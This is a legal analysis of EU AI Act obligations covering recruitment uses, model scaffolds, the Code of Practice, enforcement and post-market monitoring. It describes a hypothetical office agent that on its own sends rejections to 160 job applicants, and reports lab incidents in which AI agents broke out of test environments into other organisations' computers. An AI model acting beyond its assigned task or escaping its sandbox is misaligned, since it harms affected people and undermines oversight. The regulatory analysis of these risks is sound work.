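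This applies even if the company only uses the tool in-house, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. It also applies if a recruiter makes the final decision, because the European Commission considers human involvement irrelevant to whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a matching tool whose rankings recruiters can review and override.

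The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply either, because it excludes systems that profile people, and a tool that ranks applicants by suitability profiles them. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate characteristics such as someone's performance at work.

Even without Article 25(1)(c), the company could arguably be a provider under the ordinary definition, because it developed a new product and put it into service. Article 25(1)(c) matters more when a company builds nothing, for instance when a personnel manager pastes the same template into the assistant's normal chat window every Monday. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft, lists both using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose and creating an agent for one, such as sifting CVs, among the ways an organisation can become a provider.

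### Personnel staff who summarise CVs

The answer is less clear if a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees, including the personnel department. In Schnurr's example, personnel staff screen and rank candidates themselves, but use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees systematically. Schnurr leaves open whether this is close enough to recruitment to trigger Article 25(1)(c), and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers.

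The Commission's draft helps narrow the uncertainty. The table applies the draft's general criteria to six tasks, assuming that staff use the results when choosing whom to interview.

| Task | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convert CVs to one file format | Exempt | The task is descriptive and preparatory |
| Display employment history unaltered | Outside the recruitment category | The assistant presents facts without evaluating them |
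| Summarise each CV in half a page | Uncertain | The assistant chooses what the recruiter sees |
| Mark documents as useful or less useful | High-risk | The assistant makes a value judgement |
| Compare each candidate with the job description | High-risk | The assistant assesses suitability |
| Recommend whom to interview | High-risk | The assistant evaluates individual cases |

Summaries are hard to classify because they fall between unaltered facts and explicit evaluations. An assistant that reduces a four-page CV to ten lines has to select what to include, and it may drop a part-time qualification or emphasize a two-year gap in employment. These choices probably do little harm if the recruiter also reads the full CV, but they may determine who gets an interview if she has 300 applications and reads only the summaries.

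The same prompt could therefore count as preparatory in one department and high-risk in another. DLA Piper likewise expects the analysis to depend on practice, because support tools can drive outcomes when employers use them on a large scale or for early filtering. Telling recruiters to read every CV would help a company's case only if they had time to do it.

It also has to be clear that the company, not just one employee, changed the purpose. A recruiter who breaks company rules by asking the assistant for a ranking hasn't obviously acted on the company's behalf. But if the head of personnel circulates a ranking prompt, or the company sees rankings in its logs for months and does nothing, it can hardly call them isolated misuse. Schnurr wants guidance on cases where staff habits gradually bring a system into a high-risk area without any formal decision. These cases are hard to handle under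 a law that requires a provider to classify a system before it enters service, because no single date marks the change.

Schnurr sees the same difficulty at a university where lecturers use an assistant to write exam questions and sample answers but grade students' work by hand. The assistant never receives that work, but it could still affect grades, because a lecturer who follows its sample answer closely may mark down a correct solution that uses another method.

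### An agent that enters recruitment unprompted

Suppose the office assistant can read and send email, and an operations manager tells it to clear a shared inbox that contains 200 job applications. The assistant reads them, decides that 160 applicants don't meet the requirements, sends rejections and books interviews with the other 40. A product sold to screen job applicants would clearly be high-risk, but the manager was thinking about unanswered email, and nobody had classified the assistant as a recruitment system.

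Schnurr raises the general problem of agents whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and finds Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to it because nobody has deliberately deployed the agent for that purpose. The Commission's draft doesn't resolve this problem, because its rule on linked agentic actions requires an *intended* high-risk purpose, which seems to be missing here. The existing texts allow at least four readings.

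On the narrowest reading, no high-risk system exists, so nobody owes a conformity assessment. This reading follows the wording of Article 3(12) most closely. The European Commission writes that a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose doesn't include a listed use. In a footnote on software for evaluating tenders, it adds that a theoretical ability to select self-employed people isn't enough to make the software high-risk. Companies would also know their obligations before release. The rejected applicants would still have some protection, since EU equality law applies to access to employment. But they would lose the Act's requirements for testing, logging and human oversight, even though no person was supervising the decisions.

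A qualification in the footnote weakens this reading. The tender software stays outside the high-risk class only if its use doesn't result in the de facto selection or exclusion of a self-employed person. The Commission therefore seems willing to consider what a system does as well as what its provider says it is for.

Under a stricter reading, the draft's presumption about broadly described systems makes the agent's maker responsible from the start. A maker that advertises an agent for "whatever lands in your inbox" can foresee that job applications will land there. It can test the agent on them before release and program it to pass them to a person. But a capable agent might also take on tasks in lending, education or public benefits. Its maker would have to assess all these uses or exclude them convincingly, even though the Act was supposed to burden only a limited set of uses. A written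 exclusion might satisfy the draft without stopping the agent from doing these tasks, because the presumption depends on how the maker describes the product.

Alternatively, the company that runs the agent could become the provider under Article 25(1)(c). The company connected the inbox, its manager set the goal, and it benefits from the work. Making it responsible would give it a reason to restrict what the agent can access. But it is hard to argue that the manager modified the agent's purpose with an instruction that never mentioned recruitment. The company also couldn't have completed a conformity assessment before a use it didn't expect.

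A compromise would make the company responsible once it knows what the agent is doing. If it discovers the rejections and lets the agent handle the next batch, it has chosen to use the agent for recruitment, and Article 25(1)(c) clearly applies. This reading also sets the date when the company's duties begin. But it does not protect the first 160 applicants, and it rewards a company for not checking its logs, unless authorities also hold the company responsible for what it should have noticed.

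On the best reading of the current texts, responsibility depends on how the maker has described the agent. If the maker sold it for general use without consistent limits, the draft's presumption suggests that the maker is responsible. If the maker clearly excluded recruitment, responsibility should pass to the company once it knowingly allows the practice to continue. The high-risk rules would then not cover the first time a properly limited agent unexpectedly does recruitment work. A generous reading of "intended" would not be enough to close that gap, because Article 3(12) ties purpose to what the provider has specified, and here the provider has excluded recruitment.

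## The original model provider's duty to keep assessing systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model in the most advanced class to assess the model's systemic risk, and it sets no end date for this duty. The provider may therefore have to consider scaffolds, such as a browser and a memory, that other companies build around the model long after its release. Those companies normally don't have to assess the model's systemic risk themselves. The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025 that providers can use to show they comply with the Act, largely determines how soon the provider must consider these scaffolds and how hard it must look for them.

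### One model, one continuing assessment

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties are continuous and do not depend on an event such as a new version or a new tool. By contrast, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. The original provider therefore has to work out when its ongoing assessment must cover a new scaffold.

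In its guidelines, the European Commission regards a model as the same model throughout its "development, market availability, and use". If a provider retrains its model, connects it to a browser and sells the result under a new version number, it still has one model and one assessment to keep current. It can build on its earlier work when updating that assessment. The Commission expects the provider to take ongoing measures, as well as more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Commission doesn't say whether adding a tool is a key decision.

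This view of the lifecycle also gives some providers more time. The Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for older models to their whole lifecycle, so a provider that released a model in early 2025 and connects it to a browser in 2026 seems to keep that deadline. An older high-risk system, by contrast, loses its exemption if its design changes significantly.

### The procedure in the Code

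*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the continuing duty into a procedure for companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter. Each signatory writes a Framework describing how it manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report explaining to the AI Office why the risks of a particular model are acceptable.

Before release, the signatory must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

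After release, the signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its Framework. For example, it can define these points by time, the amount of inference computation, or the tools available to the model. If the lighter tests, monitoring or a serious incident raise concern, it must widen the assessment or repeat it in full, though it may reuse any parts that are still appropriate.

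The chapter applies to models, not systems, but its recitals call for the assessment to include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, the software others may integrate the model into, and the computing resources available when it runs. A scaffold can therefore belong in a signatory's risk assessment even though it is not part of the model.

The chapter's glossary also counts versions "with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the tools would not be part of the model. The two views are compatible because the glossary defines what a provider must examine and doesn't make the builder of a tool responsible for the model.

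### When the provider must update its Model Report

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks. The measure gives five examples of such grounds.

| Ground for an update | How a scaffold could provide it |
|---|---|
| A condition has occurred that the provider had listed in advance as one that would end its justification | The provider had listed a new tool or use as such a condition |
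| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially | The measure names "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute", alongside further training |
| The model's use or its integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially | Customers build it into a new type of agent |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | An agent built on the model attacks a network |
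| New developments suggest that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate, for example because they undermine its tests | A new scaffold gets much better results than the provider's own |

Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances are what its configuration and surroundings allow it to do.

The measure therefore expressly covers new tools, more inference compute and changes to how the model is integrated into systems, none of which requires changing the weights. For example, a provider that lets its model reason for ten times as long on each task uses no extra training compute but may still have to update its report.

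These changes require an update only if they are material, a word the Code doesn't define. Even a material change in tools is better read as evidence that the justification may have failed than as enough by itself to require an update, since the list gives examples of grounds for believing that the justification has failed. For example, a tool that lets the model run its own programs with open internet access plainly affects the risk of a cyberattack, while a calendar tool hardly affects it, even though it also gives the model a new affordance.

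The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in its two harnesses shows how hard materiality can be to judge. A provider could reasonably say that a better score on puzzle games doesn't undermine its case on biological weapons. It would have more trouble dismissing the gap if its own cyberattack tests had used a harness that discarded the model's reasoning between steps, because those results might be too low.

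The provider of a high-risk system can avoid a new assessment by planning for a change in advance. Under the Code, however, if a model provider lists in advance a condition that would make its justification fail, meeting that condition becomes a ground for updating the report. One such condition might be that the model can use the internet without supervision.

### Deadlines

A signatory has different deadlines for changes it makes itself and for changes it discovers.

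| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The provider deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update | Full assessment and updated report before the change reaches the market |
| The provider learns of other grounds for an update | "Reasonable" time after it becomes aware of them |
| The model is among the provider's most capable on the market | Updated report at least every six months, with exceptions |
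| The provider confirms an update | AI Office gets access within five business days |
| The model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Initial incident report within two days |
| The model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | Initial report within five days |
| The model is involved in a person's death | Initial report within 10 days |
| The model is involved in other serious harm, such as to health or property | Initial report within 15 days |

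The deadlines for reporting an incident run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. They also apply if the provider suspects this with reasonable likelihood, regardless of who built the scaffold. If a customer's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the provider of the underlying model has to report what it knows, including the chain of events that led to the breach.

Under the Code, a provider doesn't need the AI Office's approval for its own changes. It could confirm its updated report on Monday, launch a new browser tool on Tuesday and give the AI Office access to the report the following Monday. The provider may delay that access by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately supplies a shorter interim report.

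Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. A provider that wants to add a powerful tool every two weeks would struggle to assess each one from scratch before launch, so it has good reason to test a wide range of tools together and reuse the results.

The six-month rule is a backstop for changes the provider is slow to act on, but it has gaps. It covers only the provider's most capable models, so an older, cheaper model that thousands of agents use may get no regular update. A provider is also exempt if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

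Another exemption applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report. This wording doesn't mention changes in use or integration. If customers connect a model to new tools, the model's provider might argue that its affordances haven't changed because it could always request tools. This argument is weak because the Code lists "access to tools" among its examples of affordances and other risk sources. Even if the argument succeeded, a material change in integration could still require an update under the general test.

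### Testing the model with realistic scaffolds

The Code separates a model's ability to use tools from its access to them. Its list of capabilities includes using tools, among them software "that is not part of the model itself". A separate list of affordances and other sources of systemic risk covers access to tools, other AI models and computing power, as well as the level of human oversight and the number of users. A provider therefore has to consider both whether its model can operate a browser and whether it will have access to one.

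This affects how the provider tests the model. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can do. They can vary the scaffold, the tools, the prompts and the time for reasoning, or fine-tune the model. At a minimum, their tests must match two things:

- the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under examination
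- the context in which the provider expects people to use the model, for example through equivalent scaffolding or tool access

The provider works out the expected context from the integrations it plans or is considering. It must also look at integrations that people already use with similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out similar use of its own model.

In the opening example, the developer never tested its model with a browser, a code interpreter or memory. If the model has systemic risk and the developer has signed the chapter, this omission is hard to defend, because companies commonly connect similar models to these tools and the developer can hardly claim not to know that. The fault would lie in the developer's original assessment, before its customer had built anything.

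A developer that had tested these tools properly would probably not owe an update when one more customer connected them, because the new product would fit within what the developer had already assessed. Providers of later models now know about even a scaffold as unusual as Land's, because Land published the design.

Testing a model in the scaffold it is expected to be used with doesn't account for every later improvement, so the Code requires a safety margin when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that the tests understated what the model can do. If a model falls just short of giving useful help with a cyberattack in the provider's own scaffold, the provider should be slow to call the risk acceptable, because a customer may build a better scaffold.

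### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model after release, partly to find out whether its report needs updating. They must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. The Code suggests 11 methods, including user feedback, rewards for finding faults, privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, and monitoring software repositories, known malware and social media for patterns of use. Signatories must consider these methods but don't have to use all of them.

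Some of the provider's duties are stricter. If it also sells or uses AI systems that contain its own model, it must monitor the model in those systems. The provider must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. These evaluators can build scaffolds that the provider didn't think of. The provider normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

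Signatories must also keep a description of how others integrate the model into AI systems, but only as far as they know. The Code doesn't require a provider to ask every customer for an inventory of its tools. Providers therefore have some incentive not to look, since the "reasonable" time for an update starts only when they become aware of the grounds for one. The monitoring duty limits that incentive, because a provider that ignored an obvious change in how people used its model wouldn't have monitored it appropriately.

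### Three scaffolds built after release

After a signatory releases a model with systemic risk, someone may give it a browser, a code interpreter and lasting memory. The signatory's duties then depend on who adds these and how they access the model.

| Builder of the scaffold | What the provider can see | What the provider must do | What the builder owes under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | The complete product | Assess any material change before launch and monitor the product | The duty in full, as the model's provider |
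| A customer using an API | Requests, answers and much of the tool use | Monitor, and update its report in reasonable time if the risk case no longer holds | Nothing |
| A stranger using open weights | Only what becomes public | Prepare before release, then watch for public evidence and update if necessary | Nothing |

When the provider adds these tools through its own scaffold, it changes what the model can do in practice, so it must decide whether its earlier justification still holds. If the change materially undermines that justification, the provider must complete the full assessment before launch. Adding the tools counts as a change to the model and not only to a product, even though the weights are the same, because under the glossary a version with access to different tools is still a version of the model.

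The same applies if the provider offers the tools only as an option that each API customer can switch on, because offering them is still a deliberate change by the provider.

When a customer builds a scaffold around a model using an API (application programming interface), the customer's software sends requests to the model on the provider's servers. The software has to send the model a list of available tools and the result of each action, so this information usually passes through those servers. The provider can therefore see, for example, that the model has a browser and which pages it requests. The provider may not see whether a person approves each action, how well the customer has isolated the code interpreter or whether another company's model checks the answers. Its contracts and privacy promises may also restrict what it stores.

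A change across many customers is more likely to alter risk at the level of the whole Union than a single office assistant, which will rarely do so. If the share of requests from agents that run their own code rose from 5% to 60% in four months, the provider would have reason to check whether its tests still reflected real use. It couldn't complete an assessment before a change it didn't control, so the rule about assessment before launch can't sensibly apply. But if a later assessment showed the risk was no longer acceptable, the provider would have to act, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access.

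The customer has no duty to assess systemic risk unless it becomes the model's provider, normally by crossing the one-third compute threshold. But the European Commission confirms that the Act gives a company building on a model the right to lodge a reasoned complaint with the AI Office if it believes the model's provider is breaking the rules.

Someone unknown to the provider can download a model's weights, build a scaffold around the model and run it on private computers, where the provider has no logs and can't switch anything off. The provider learns of the scaffold only if the builder publishes it, someone reports it or it causes an incident. If the provider learns from a public repository that the scaffold makes the model much better at finding software vulnerabilities, it must consider an update. If the builder keeps the scaffold private, the provider may never learn of any grounds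 for one.

A provider that releases a model's weights openly must still comply with Article 55, but many of the available responses come too late, because withdrawing the model from a website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The provider therefore has to do most of its work before release, by testing the model against skilled misuse and checking whether its safeguards survive further training. The Code suggests staging access, for example by not publishing the weights at first.

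It is unclear how long the monitoring must last. Under the Code, it ends when the model is retired from the market. If the provider removes its own download page but other websites still host copies, the model is arguably still available there. The Commission's inclusion of "use" in the lifecycle supports this reading, but a provider could reasonably ask how to monitor a model it stopped distributing years ago.

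An outside developer who adds a scaffold to a model has no obligations under Article 55 for doing so. This is the weakest point of the arrangement, because the only person who knows about a dangerous new combination may have no duty to test or report it.

### Designating a model because of its tools

Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so the provider of a less capable model has no duties under it, even if a customer builds an unusually powerful agent with that model. Article 51(1)(b) partly closes this gap by allowing the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

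Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the training data and compute, the types of input and output, and the number of users. The Commission must also consider evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can therefore still qualify, partly because of what it can do with a scaffold.

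The Commission has previously stated that scaffolding can turn a model below the compute threshold into one with systemic risk. The designation section of the final guidelines doesn't mention scaffolding, but the criteria in Annex XIII are compatible with that view. The case for designation would be strongest if many customers used the model with similar tools, because that would be evidence about the model and its reach. One customer's elaborate scaffold is weaker evidence about the model itself, particularly if it also relies on models from other companies.

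Designation applies to the model, and the model's provider takes on the resulting duties. According to the European Commission, these duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. The builder of the scaffold has no role in this procedure and acquires no duties from it, unless it is also the model's provider.

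Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights, and thousands of businesses then use it in agents that run their own code. If the Commission designated the model, the developer would have to assess its systemic risk and would lose any open-source exemption from the documentation duties. Nothing would change for the businesses whose scaffolds helped to cause the designation. The developer is the party best placed to test the model across many uses, but the arrangement may still seem unfair because the developer is much less able to control those uses once the weights are public.

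Adding tools can also matter if a provider has persuaded the Commission that its model doesn't present systemic risk despite crossing 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. For example, if the provider had described the model as unable to use tools, it would have to report a plan to connect the model to a browser, and the Commission could reverse its decision.

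### Companies that have and haven't signed

The published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company can opt out of individual chapters. When the Code opened for signature in summer 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code.

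Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. The provider wouldn't have to copy Measure 7.6, but it would need a convincing way to notice and respond to new tools and uses. It could, for example, repeat its full tests every three months with the latest scaffolds. It should also expect more requests for information, including about changes to its models after release.

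The procedure suits large companies better than small ones. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. Smaller signatories can submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with monitoring, but they would still have to track what outside developers build with their models.

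### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. According to Mondaq, the Commission's August requests for information on safety covered independent evaluations and monitoring after release, which are two of the main ways a provider would learn about a new scaffold. The Commission hasn't named the recipients of these requests.

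No enforcement action made public so far concerns a scaffold built by a customer or a stranger. In the closest case, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during the companies' own cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, Anthropic's testing partner had misconfigured the environment and given Claude real internet access instead of a simulation. This access created the danger without any change to the model's weights.

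The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November. KultureGeek reports that the Commission wants to know, among other things, how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

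It isn't certain that the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its reach. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official described a narrower exemption in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, under which the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

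This statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own guidelines, under which the lifecycle and the continuous assessment begin with the main training run. The dispute matters less for scaffolds built after release, because by then the model is on the market under any interpretation. It could still arise if a provider privately tested a new scaffold on a model it already sold. Since the Commission treats every version as the same model, the provider would struggle to argue that it was only researching an unreleased one.

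The incidents may also affect companies that the Commission isn't investigating. Under Measure 7.6, a serious incident involving a similar model can be grounds for updating a Model Report. A signatory whose model has similar capabilities and tool access may therefore need to check whether its safety case depends on a sandbox that could fail in the same way.

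## Post-market monitoring of high-risk systems and information between companies

The provider of a high-risk AI system must monitor it throughout its lifetime, even if nobody modifies it. Monitoring can therefore reveal effects of a scaffold that the rules on substantial modification miss. But a provider often needs information from its customers and suppliers to find and fix such problems, and the AI Act requires them to share it only in some cases.

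### The monitoring cycle

Suppose a care-home operator uses a recruitment tool to shortlist nurses. The tool checks each applicant's licence using a browser, which the vendor restricted to the national nursing register and covered in the first conformity assessment. A year later, the register moves nurses who trained abroad to a separate page. The tool can't find them, treats them as unlicensed and ranks them last. Nobody has changed the tool's weights, prompts or code, so there is no modification that could require a new assessment.

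The vendor still has a duty to look for problems like this. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires a provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its system's performance to evaluate whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the effort should be proportionate to the technology and the risks. The provider sets out its approach in a monitoring plan. Under a sensible plan for this tool, the vendor would count failed licence checks and compare how often different groups of applicants reach the shortlist.

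The tool's logs should help. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help to identify a risk or a substantial modification (Schnurr, 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*). Here, the logs would show a sudden rise in licence checks that found nothing.

The care-home operator, as the deployer, has its own duties under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. It must monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions, pass relevant information to the vendor and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Effective monitoring depends heavily on the quality of the instructions.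 If they only require recruiters to check that each shortlist contains ten names, the operator may not notice which candidates the tool leaves out.

The vendor then uses the findings in its risk management, which Article 9 requires it to continue throughout the system's life. It may have considered what would happen if the register went offline, but not if the register worked normally and left out one group. The vendor now has to assess that risk and check whether other registers could cause the same problem.

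If the vendor has reason to think the tool no longer complies with the Act, Article 20 requires it to act immediately. It must bring the tool back into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The vendor could switch off the licence check the same day and repair it later.

The vendor may also have to report the fault as a serious incident under Article 73. Serious incidents cover death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Ranking nurses last because they trained abroad may be unlawful discrimination, so the fault could qualify. The vendor would normally have to report it within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

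After reporting, the provider must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. While investigating, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities, so the vendor should keep a copy of the faulty version. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duty.

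Reports normally go to the authority in the member state where the incident occurred. Under the 2026 amendment, they go to the AI Office instead if it supervises the system, as it often does when one company has developed both the model and the product.

The parts of this cycle start at different times. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives August 2026 as the start of Articles 72 and 73 for systems in regulated products, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties begin only on the postponed high-risk dates. Articles 9 and 20 also start on those dates. A vendor that starts monitoring before the postponed dates would have to rely on its contracts to get reports from customers.

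### The template for monitoring plans

The original Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of the elements they must include, by 2 February 2026. Under the amendment, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin for Annex III systems.

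Providers must still have a plan. The European Parliament and Council wanted to let each provider fit its monitoring to its own organisation. That flexibility could suit products with unusual scaffolds, since a standard form might not cover browsers or memories. But without a binding list of elements, a provider can more easily write a plan that tracks the model's accuracy and omits the external services the product depends on. Authorities will also find it harder to compare plans.

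Manufacturers of medical devices and some other regulated products can add the AI elements to their existing monitoring plans, as long as the level of protection is equivalent. Some financial institutions have the same option.

### Correcting a fault without a new assessment

Article 16, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, lists conformity assessment and corrective action as separate duties. A provider can therefore be required to correct its system because of a monitoring result without having to repeat the conformity assessment. A new assessment is needed only if someone substantially modifies the system, and the correction itself can be such a modification.

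The vendor of the nursing tool could repair the licence check so that it reads both pages of the register. This would restore the behaviour that the vendor originally assessed, so it should count as maintenance. The vendor could instead let the tool search the whole web for evidence of an applicant's qualifications. That might fix the immediate problem, but it would probably require a new assessment because it would expose the tool to unreliable pages and hidden instructions that the first assessment didn't cover.

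A vendor has a financial reason to prefer the smallest repair. That is usually harmless, but it can lead to a series of patches on a design that needs replacing. Article 20 limits this by requiring the correction to make the system comply, regardless of cost.

Systems covered by the transitional exemption in Article 111(2) seem to be exempt from monitoring too, because the European Parliament and Council let them stay on the market "without any additional obligations". If the nursing tool had reached the market in mid-2027, the vendor would have had no duty under Article 72 to look for the fault, and the change to the register wouldn't have ended the exemption.

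### Systems outside the high-risk class

Articles 72 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't cover the office assistant from the opening example. If its new memory caused it to reveal one client's plans to another, its maker would have no duty under these articles to look for the problem. The articles also wouldn't help the first applicants rejected by the agent clearing a shared inbox, if its maker had properly excluded recruitment as a use. The model's provider might notice a pattern if it monitors its model under the Code of Practice, but that monitoring concerns systemic risk and may miss a fault in one product.

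General market surveillance law offers limited protection. According to Schnurr, it applies to every AI system the Act covers and requires providers to inform the authorities if they have reason to believe that their system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't require them to set up a monitoring system, so a provider that never checks how its AI system behaves may not learn of a risk it would have to report.

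The amendment creates a narrow exception for systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Providers of such systems need adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The requirement applies to a general image generator even though it isn't high-risk.

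Extending Article 72 to every system would bring many harmless products into a regime that legislators reserved for certain uses. Schnurr suggests that industry could instead set up a shared incident database, as aviation and cybersecurity have done, partly because serious incidents will also happen outside the high-risk class. Such a database could alert the makers of similar products to a fault in a common browser tool, but somebody would still have to notice the fault first.

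### Four linked systems in a hospital

Faults that arise between products can be especially hard to notice. In Schnurr's hospital example, four high-risk systems from different vendors have each passed their own conformity assessment and work acceptably alone. The hospital's clinical information system sends results from one to the next.

| System | What it does | What it receives from another system |
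|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of major complications, or of death within 30 days, before an operation | Nothing |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation | The risk rating from A |
| C | Warns staff if a patient deteriorates on the ward | The risk class from A, which determines how readily it raises an alarm |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and decide on discharges | The probability of deterioration from C |

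System A's vendor carries out the planned recalibration described earlier, and nobody changes B, C or D.

System C raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, to spare nurses constant false alarms. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more are classed as high-risk. Before the update, A gave a frail 82-year-old a risk of 12%, and C would have raised an alarm once her heart rate passed 110. A now gives her 8%, so C doesn't raise an alarm until her heart rate reaches 125. The new estimate may be more accurate, but C's vendor chose the alarm levels using patients classified by the old version of A. C may now miss some patients who are getting worse, and may pass misleading probabilities to D. B also receives different ratings and may suggest a less cautious dose.

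The tests for substantial modification are applied to each product separately, so they miss this problem. Monitoring is more likely to catch it because it covers C's performance, whatever the cause. Article 72 also requires monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems. This is relevant for C because it uses A's output to decide when to warn staff. A's vendor may have a similar duty, but might not know that the hospital has connected the two products.

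The hospital is the only party certain to know how the systems fit together. But its monitoring duty is based on each product's instructions, which may not mention the other products. Article 26 also requires a deployer that controls a system's input data to ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The hospital's own software sends A's ratings to C, so there is a good argument that the hospital controls this input and should check it after A changes.

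Monitoring may also be slow. If C normally misses 2% of deteriorating patients and the update doubles that rate, a hospital with 200 such patients a year would expect eight missed cases instead of four. Even without the update, it would see eight or more by chance in about one year in twenty, so a single hospital could struggle to detect the problem. C's vendor can combine data from many hospitals, but the effect would appear only in those that also use A, and the vendor could miss it in the average unless it analysed those hospitals separately.

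Once C's vendor has reason to consider that C no longer performs as the Act requires, it must correct C, even though another company caused the problem. It could recalibrate C to suit A's new ratings, but if it hadn't planned for this in its first assessment, the recalibration could be a substantial modification and require a new assessment. A's vendor might not have to do anything, because its update was planned and improved its own product. A warning before the update would have let the hospital test the two systems together, which would have been much safer than waiting for missed alarms.

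### Who must tell whom

The Act has no general duty for companies to inform each other about changes. It contains several narrower duties instead.

| Who must share information | With whom | What they must share | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Provider | Relevant monitoring data, risks and serious incidents | Article 26(5) |
| Provider | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers | Corrective actions | Article 20 |
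| Original provider | New provider of a modified system | Documentation, known faults and technical access | Article 25(2) |
| Supplier of a system, model, tool or other input | Provider of a high-risk system | Whatever the provider needs in order to comply, as agreed in writing | Article 25(4) |
| Modifier | Original provider | Nothing expressly | None |

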